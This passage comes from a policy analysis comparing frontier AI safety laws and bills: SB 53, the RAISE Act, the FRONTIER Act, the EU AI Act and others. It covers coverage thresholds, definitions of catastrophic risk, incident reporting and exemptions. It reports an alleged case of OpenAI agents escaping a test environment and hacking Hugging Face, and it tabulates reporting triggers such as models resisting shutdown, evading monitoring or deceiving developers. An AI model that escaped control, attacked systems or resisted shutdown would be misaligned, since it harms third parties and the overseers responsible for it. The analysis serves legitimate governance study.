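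OpenAI dealt with this problem in advance in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Anterola and colleagues note that the framework's concept of "marginal risk" makes OpenAI's risk assessment depend partly on what other developers do. If a rival releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A developer that uses such a clause has not modified its framework, so the 30-day rule does not apply. But the conditions are part of the framework, so a developer that skipped one would break its own rules and therefore SB 53.

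The condition about overall risk is harder to apply than it looks. Say 1,000 people seek help with an attack, and each tries two models. Company A's safeguards stop 99% of them and its rival's stop 80%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 208 people get help from at least one model:

1,000 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.80) = 208

If A relaxes its safeguards to 85%, the number of people who get help rises to 320, even though A is still more careful than its rival. But if A's safeguards miss only people whom the rival's would also miss, 200 get help whether or not A relaxes them, so relaxing them does no extra harm. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides which assumption is closer to the truth.

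### The case for letting developers write the rule

A legislature that wanted to set the safety level itself would have to know where to put it, and the science is not ready. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. For each way of causing harm, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

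The harm added by AI is the difference between total expected harm with and without it. For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success cause an expected $100 million of damage. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the chance to 2%, the total is $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had to use their own judgement for many of the inputs. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. Legislators who put a figure in a statute would have been guessing and would have needed another act to correct it, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks.

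Publishing safety plans is supposed to discipline companies, because employees, investors and journalists can hold a company to what it wrote, and rivals can hardly call a commitment impossible once another company has made it. According to SB 53's findings, voluntary reporting had been too uneven to protect the public, so even a law that only required every company to publish would be an improvement.

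One objection to these duties is that a company has every reason to write rules it will find easy to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

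No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation, a problem that SB 53's duty to justify changes should partly address.

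The benchmark came from an earlier paper by a member of the same team. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The companies may also do more than they write down, but under SB 53 only what they write down is enforceable as a framework, so the vagueness matters more in law than it did when the documents were voluntary.

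Even definite commitments are hard to compare. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight, according to Anterola and colleagues. But Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. If customers and journalists cannot tell which company has promised less, they put little pressure on it.

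### Alleged breaches up to December 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cyber rating did not by itself trigger the requirement. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. The Attorney General's office would not comment.

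It is hard to tell whether a clarification published with the release records what OpenAI had always meant or changes the framework just when the original wording became inconvenient. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish a justification. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally, but it has no rule for interpreting a company's own framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would give developers a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

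In the state's first major case against a frontier developer, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the wording of SB 53's penalty clause. But the laws he cites at the head of the complaint are the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

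One likely reason is that Bonta wants court orders as well as penalties, and SB 53 doesn't provide for court orders. An internal policy may also lie outside the published framework. SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

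The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A loss of control, for instance, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Bonta says OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. However, the duty to follow a framework has no injury requirement. If OpenAI committed to isolation or monitoring in its published framework and did not provide it, the company could have breached that duty regardless of the damage. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53's own penalty clause was publicly known.

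### Audits, minimum contents and outside verifiers

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Other legislatures had already moved toward stronger requirements.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits. An audit helps when outsiders cannot tell that a company is breaking its promises, but it helps less when the company's safety framework requires little.

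The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements for a framework's contents. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to begin setting these requirements by rule, and to set criteria for which changes to a framework count as material. In the example of the shortened tests, a federal minimum of four weeks would let the developer cut testing from eight weeks to four, but not to two. The Act would also require the developer to publish a redacted version of its annual audit report.

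Independent verification organizations would judge the largest developers' precautions. They could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether these organizations were independent of the AI industry.

How much any outside check is worth depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot establish trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors lean heavily on what the company tells them. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is one level up, with more confidential information and a view of the whole organisation.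 Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. A law that simply demands an annual audit may therefore buy less assurance than its sponsors expect. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain from such a law, but their account of what auditors can't yet do hardly helps to sell it.)

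Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues note. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. It may also skip this evaluation if it searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a company may also fail to attract suitable evaluators because it offers poor access or too little time.

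## Which developers are covered: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

A safety framework, an annual audit and a set of incident reports cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Legislatures therefore use compute, revenue and spending thresholds to spare small firms, much as treaty-makers used tonnage thresholds to spare small chemical plants.

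The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) say the bill aims to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The bill at first identified large developers by compute alone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then added a revenue test, initially $100 million, to protect start-ups. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, gave a similar reason for that bill's spending test. He said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to large investments lets smaller innovators build technology without "unnecessary federal red tape".

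Each threshold measures something different. A training compute threshold misses models that become highly capable with few operations. Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but a company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. A development spending threshold covers such a company but misses one that spends little. Some bills count only the cost of compute, which falls as chips improve, so a training run that costs $100 million this year may fall below a $100 million threshold next year, even though the resulting model is no safer. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other possible measures, including benchmark scores, the number of users and the number of parameters.

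### The tests

The main laws and proposals combine these numbers as follows:

- The EU AI Act uses compute and has no revenue or spending test. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 operations and the strictest duties at 10^25. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the strictest duties.
- SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its full set of duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenues. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same two tests.
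- The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, also starts at 10^26 operations. A "large" developer must in addition have had more than $50 million in gross revenues *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenues *and* at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.
- Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, proposes a compute figure of 10^25 operations and a choice of two company tests. A developer above that figure is covered if its annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million *or* its yearly AI research and development costs more than $1 billion.
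- Michigan's H.B. 4668, still at an early stage when CSIS surveyed it, has no compute figure. A developer must have spent more than $5 million on compute for the model and more than $100 million on compute for its models in total over the previous 12 months.

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. The draft therefore probably contains the same test, but press accounts give no thresholds for it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures only to the framework.

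The revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act can't be compared directly, because the federal bill adds up revenue over three years. A developer that averages $17 million a year meets the bill's $50 million threshold, so in annual terms the federal threshold is about one-thirtieth of California's.

### Four developers

Four invented developers show how differently the tests work. Each offers its model in the EU and in all the American states concerned.

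- Company A earns $20 billion a year, mostly from AI. It has spent $30 billion on AI development in three years and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- Laboratory B has no revenue. It has spent $3 billion in three years, half of it on research and development in the past year, including $600 million on compute. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations.
- Firm C earns $30 million a year and has a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. The training cost $30 million, out of $40 million the firm spent on compute in the past year.
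- Firm D earns $50 million a year. It trained a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and its model is nearly as capable as the best. The final run took 4 × 10^24 operations and cost $6 million, but with the models it built along the way the firm spent $120 million on compute in the past year.

| Test | A: $20 billion revenue | B: no revenue, $3 billion spent | C: small firm, 2 × 10^25 | D: cheap distilled model |
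|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Basic duties, unless the AI Office designates the model |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Full duties | Lower tier only | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Lowest tier only | Outside | Outside |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Covered | Covered | Outside | Covered |

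All the tests cover A, so a legislature concerned only with today's largest companies could choose any of them. Only the EU covers C, because C's model is above 10^25 FLOP and company size doesn't matter there. The EU's basic documentation and copyright duties apply to D automatically, but only Michigan's bill would impose safety duties on D without action by an official. If D had spent $90 million on compute for the same model instead of $120 million, that bill would not cover it.

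### "And" against "or"

Laboratory B has spent $3 billion but has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would not count it as large, because the Act requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as meeting the $1 billion spending threshold. Anthropic's wording would count it as large because high spending alone is enough.

Adding a condition with "and" can only remove companies from a tier, while adding one with "or" can only bring companies in. The FRONTIER Act's spending test therefore narrows its large tier, although the low revenue figure widens it. Take a developer that earns $600 million a year from a profitable software business and has spent $700 million on AI in three years. It is large in California but not under the federal bill. Another developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion is large under the federal bill but not in California. (South Korea's test is cumulative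 too.)

An earlier federal draft was more lenient toward B. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte circulated in June 2026, was aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that it set a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", whereas the state laws use compute alone. A critic of the draft pointed out that a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties under the draft. In *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the same critic considered this problem fixed in the FRONTIER Act.

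The July bill fixes only part of the problem. Any developer above 10^26 operations, including B, would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports. But B would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or a registration until its revenue over three years passed $50 million. One modest licensing deal could take B past that threshold, and B would decide when to sign it.

California has even less power to enforce B's duties. The lower tier requires B to publish transparency reports, report incidents and keep its public statements honest, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, a limit New York copied. To act against B, California's Attorney General would have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law on which he based his suit against OpenAI. If B kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and only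 large developers must provide regular summaries of the risks from in-house use. California might therefore not be officially told of such a model until after an accident.

There are reasonable arguments for requiring revenue. A company with paying customers usually has many people using its model, and it can pay for audits without cutting research. A laboratory that relies on investors' money may have to close if a single funding round fails. But a laboratory that can spend $1.5 billion in a year can afford an auditor, and the harms in these laws include a model escaping its developer's control, which can happen even if the developer has no customers.

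The "or" wording that Anthropic prefers would make very little difference to Anthropic itself, because its revenue is far above $500 million and the rules would cover it either way. The wording would mainly add well-funded rivals that have not started selling. Anthropic has also changed its proposed revenue cut-off. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending.

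### What counts as revenue, and whose

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count gross revenues from any business, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI. A carmaker with $20 billion in sales and $10 million in AI income that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a large developer in California. Under Anthropic's test, it would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's version is easier to check because companies already report total revenue, while a company that sells AI inside other products has to decide how much of each sale to count as AI revenue.

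The FRONTIER Act, if in force, could cover a fast-growing company sooner than California's SB 53. If Laboratory B won its first customers in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would count as large under SB 53 on 1 January 2028, because that law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, Laboratory B would be assessed on the first day of each month, so it could count as large within weeks. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after enactment if that was later.

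All three American texts count the revenue of affiliates, so that a rich company cannot avoid the thresholds by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with no revenue. California defines an affiliate as any person that "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would exclude a parent with $20 billion in revenue that owned its AI laboratory directly, and a laboratory with no income of its own would drop to the lowest tier. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well interpret the definition to include direct control, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding California's phrase "directly or indirectly".

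The bill's spending test counts security and evaluation, as well as training, as AI-related development expenditures. A company that has spent $950 million on development would therefore cross the $1 billion threshold by spending another $60 million on safety testing. Few companies are likely to cut safety work to stay below the threshold, since most of their spending goes elsewhere, but Congress could exclude security and evaluation spending with little downside.

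### Distilled models and the clause New York removed

According to JD Supra, before the 2026 amendment the RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, and defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. CSIS thinks the legislature was reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its training reportedly cost about $6 million, though its full development cost seems to have been much higher.

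The clause would have had less effect than this suggests. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", meaning companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Firm D's $6 million model would have counted as a frontier model, but most of the firm's $120 million went on earlier models that probably did not. If D made only distilled models of this cost, it would have needed seventeen to pass $100 million.

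The RAISE Act's old wording would have mattered more for Company A. Suppose A spends $8 million distilling its flagship into a small model, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The old act would have covered the small model because A was clearly a large developer under its test. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, A's revenue still makes it a large developer, but the small model is not a frontier model because neither act adds the flagship's compute to the total for a new model trained on its outputs. A therefore does not have to extend its safety framework to the small model or publish a transparency report when it releases the model.

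Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced the compute-cost tests with California's $500 million revenue test. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators dropped distillation because they saw that naming one technique would miss others that also produce small, powerful models. That may be so, but the clause may also have been lost because the amended act follows the definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word, and SB 53 has no distillation clause. The objection about other techniques is fair, but it is a better argument for a broader clause than for having none.

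### Who may move the numbers

Lawmakers have reason to raise a compute threshold over time because, as companies train larger models, a fixed figure starts to cover models well behind the frontier. They also have reason to lower it, since better training methods let smaller models reach abilities that once took far more compute.

The second trend can be fast. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, and a model now needs 2 × 10^26 operations to give useful help with a biological weapon. In two years the same ability would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold but still above the EU's. A year later it would take about 7.4 × 10^24, below both.

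The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also mentions only increases. The Under Secretary must review the figures at least every two years and publish the result. This limit can conflict with the bill's criteria, which require the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances made models of 2.2 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but Congress would have to pass another act to set one.

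A one-way power, which lets officials narrow the law's coverage but not widen it, assures companies below the threshold that no official can bring them in. Legislators who fear that a regulator will keep expanding its own authority may value that assurance, and a start-up can cite it to investors. But the law can then adapt quickly only when the risk turns out to be smaller than Congress thought.

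The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can designate a single model below 10^25 operations without lowering the threshold for everyone, so designation is the only power in this group that could reach Firm D quickly. But it leaves small firms less certain about their future duties, and the office must find out that a model is dangerous before designating it.

California's legislature kept the power to change the thresholds. The Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations. It must aim for a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to "well-resourced" developers. Laboratory B fits that description, so the department could recommend adding a spending test. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow, so an increase in a federal threshold could lead to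 a higher one in California.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this to the EU's power of designation, but the Attorney General could only have proposed a response, which the legislature would have had to pass into law. The enacted findings still state that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

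New York's amended act does not expressly allow anyone to change the thresholds, and a regulator could hardly use its general rule-making power to replace a number the legislature set. From 2028, the state office that administers the act can recommend changes in an annual report.

### Compute, company size or capability

Governor Newsom made the best-known case against size-based thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. In the passage CSIS quotes, he warned that a law for the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold and added a revenue test that limits the main duties to fewer developers. His argument applies at least as strongly to SB 53, though a false sense of security may matter less in a law that mainly requires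 disclosure.

Company-level triggers suit duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting whistleblowers, securing computer systems and appointing responsible managers. Outsiders can also check revenue in a listed company's accounts, while they can usually only estimate the compute behind a closed model. But revenue does not measure danger, which is why none of the texts in the table relies on it alone.

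Once a company test protects small firms, however, the compute threshold no longer has to. Lowering SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 for large developers only would not add to the burden on Firm C, which earns too little to count as large. It would cover more models from companies that already employ compliance staff. Anthropic's framework takes this approach, with a low compute threshold and a high company threshold. It also counts only AI-derived revenue, which excludes most banks and carmakers that train a medium-sized model for their own use. The framework still does not cover Firms C and D if their models turn out to be dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

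Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no fixed compute figure, and would give the federal government access to such models for testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A developer could not escape that definition by training cheaply. But it also can't know whether the law applies to its model until it has trained and tested it. That matters less for a bill about access to finished models than for one that requires a safety framework before training ends. A developer might also test lightly and report that it found no qualifying capabilities.

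A legislature could apply strict duties automatically to models above a compute or spending threshold and let officials add models below it on the basis of capability. The EU's test comes closest to this. A small firm would then face strict duties only after an official had given reasons, which addresses most of the concern about start-ups. This approach would still require an agency with enough skilled staff to notice such models in time.

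### How many models and companies this covers

CSIS counts three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released between February and July 2025. CSIS infers that SB 53 would cover only these models and their two developers.

That conclusion is almost certainly too narrow, because the count leaves out closed 2026 models whose compute Epoch AI cannot estimate. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although CSIS reports that the White House considered government review before release because of that model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework suggests that the company considers itself covered. CSIS also overlooks the act's lower tier, which has no minimum revenue.

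The EU count of about eighteen models above 10^25 has the same gap and is best read as a minimum. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Missing compute figures affect this estimate less because the tier also depends on revenue and spending, but private companies' spending over 36 months is partly guesswork too.

Official figures should start to appear in 2027, because New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements its amended act requires. The list will name companies but not their models, and it will leave out developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including any that resemble Laboratory B.

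## Which harms and activities are covered, and which are exempt

A developer can exceed every compute and revenue threshold and still have no duty to address a particular danger if the statute's definition of harm excludes it. In SB 53, the safety framework, the risk assessments and part of the incident reporting all depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's amended RAISE Act has an identical definition, as Gluck notes, and the FRONTIER Act's is similar.

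### Catastrophic risk, phrase by phrase

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes dangers that no careful developer could have anticipated. That limit makes sense for a duty to plan, since nobody can plan for the unimaginable, but less sense for a duty to report. One kind of reportable incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A model might help someone turn a harmless industrial microbe into a weapon that kills 200 people, when no scientist had thought this possible. Read literally, this part of the act would not require the developer to report those deaths, although the state might learn more from them than from an accident it expected.

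"Material" excludes remote possibilities, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that a model will help start an epidemic. The act sets no minimum probability, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is a harder case. That risk amounts to ten expected deaths, and a court that considered the size of the disaster as well as its probability would probably call it material, though a developer that considered only the probability might not.

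The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm. A chatbot that translates a train timetable for a bomber does not contribute enough, but the model need not be the main cause of the harm. According to Gluck, an earlier version of New York's bill set a higher threshold. What the developer did had to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, and the harm had to be a likely result of it.

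The casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires *more than* 50, so an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 20 falls one victim short. The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Property can be intangible, so wiped databases probably count, but lost income probably doesn't. If a model shut down a payment network for three days, shops might lose $3 billion in sales without losing anything they already owned.

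Under SB 53, the harm must arise from a "single incident". If a model helps forty poisoners who each kill five people, it has contributed to 200 deaths, but each poisoning falls well below the threshold. The rule is less clear when one cause has scattered effects, such as a faulty update that makes thousands of copies of a model attack different companies on the same day. Because SB 53 does not define "incident", a developer could argue that there were thousands of incidents, and the Attorney General could argue that there was one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers went to court over similar wording, disputing whether the two aircraft had caused one "occurrence" or two.

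The list of causes narrows the definition most. The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The list leaves out harm caused by a model's incompetence. For example, a model running a chemical company's valves might follow its instructions but make a mistake that kills 60 workers. A human operator making the same mistake would ordinarily be guilty of manslaughter at most, which is not on the list.

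Suppose a gang uses a model to write malicious software and does $5 billion of damage with it. California's law would not cover this either, because the gang supervised the attack throughout and the law's weapons clause does not include cyber weapons. The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause does include them, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill also drops California's "expert-level" requirement and makes coverage depend on whether the help was otherwise publicly available, so even modest help would count if the user could not have found it elsewhere.

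A short, closed list helps developers, who can build tests for a few named dangers but not for everything that might go wrong. Workplace safety and product liability law already deal with accidents like the one at the chemical plant, but mostly after they happen. SB 53 does not require developers to look for such risks beforehand.

### Public information, federal activity and share prices

SB 53 also excludes several risks that would otherwise meet the definition. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists three of these exclusions among the late changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

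A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This is so that developers do not have to guard information that any library supplies. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model assembles public facts. Every step of a dangerous procedure may appear somewhere in 300 scientific papers, while the model puts the steps in order and explains how to correct common mistakes. The exclusion probably does not apply in that case, because no public source offers the working procedure in a similar form. A developer also can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, because the other source must not be a foundation model.

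California's law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." This partly restates constitutional law, since states already have little power to regulate federal agencies. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of foreign governments or California's own agencies.

A loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If a model steals $100 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lose $2 billion in value, only the $100 million counts toward the threshold. Share prices react to rumours and may recover within days, so counting these losses would make meeting the threshold depend partly on investor sentiment. But the exclusion also leaves out any part of the fall that reflects lasting damage, such as customers who have left for good.

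### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the effects must be able to spread at scale. The definition has no casualty threshold, single-incident rule or closed list of causes. The forty poisoners could qualify, and so could the manipulation of an election in which nobody is hurt. The chemical plant might not, because simpler software could make the same mistake and the harm stays in one place.

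The wider European definition gives companies less certainty, because a developer can't calculate a "significant impact" the way it can count 51 victims. The Code of Practice reduces the problem by naming four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks through a process of their own. In practice, the European and Californian lists overlap more than the two definitions suggest, and manipulation is the clearest difference.

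The EU Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for what must be reported. It means an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. SB 53 also requires a report after a single death or injury, but only if the cause was loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights.

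### What developers must report, and how soon

Two more federal bills deal with incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department designate models by their capabilities, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Moran also joined Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large operators to be able to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security.

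| Instrument | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery |
| Amended RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
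| FRONTIER Act | Access to weights or loss of control, with or without harm; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown; hiding from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | 15 days from becoming aware |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; access to weights; certain dangerous capabilities | 7 days from discovery |

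The Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents.

California and New York also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". In California, however, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only once somebody has died or been hurt. If a developer lost control of a model that seemed likely to kill someone within hours, it would not have to warn anyone before the first injury, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way California's act describes. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but an emergency rule should not depend on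 voluntary warnings.

### Research and development before release

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Researchers build many models that never reach a customer, and a company that had to document each one would build fewer. Heavy duties on testing could also discourage the tests that reveal dangers. But a model can do harm before anyone buys it, if someone steals its weights or it escapes from a test. The exemption for scientific research is fairly safe for now, since few purely scientific projects can afford to train frontier models. The exemption for models not yet on sale matters more, because every commercial model goes through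 that stage.

Article 55, by contrast, requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their most capable models, as well as from their sale and use. One way to reconcile this with Article 2 is to let a company experiment freely until it has a model it intends to sell, and then hold it responsible for all of that model's development. The Code of Practice is similar in that signatories commit to managing risk throughout a model's life. A company that never intended to release a model could still rely on Article 2.

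SB 53 has no general research exemption, but it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. "Deploy" does not include giving the model to others "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so a developer can give outside testers access without triggering the report. A company that gave 5,000 business customers a six-month "evaluation version" would find it hard to claim that evaluation was the primary purpose, especially if it charged them.

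New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to Gluck. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt an entity that operates or provides a system for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". Because of the word "only", a university that licensed its model to one paying company would lose the exemption. But "non-commercial" could cover a well-funded charity that gives a dangerous system away.

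### Open-source release

Under Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, some documentation duties "shall not apply" to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider then need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

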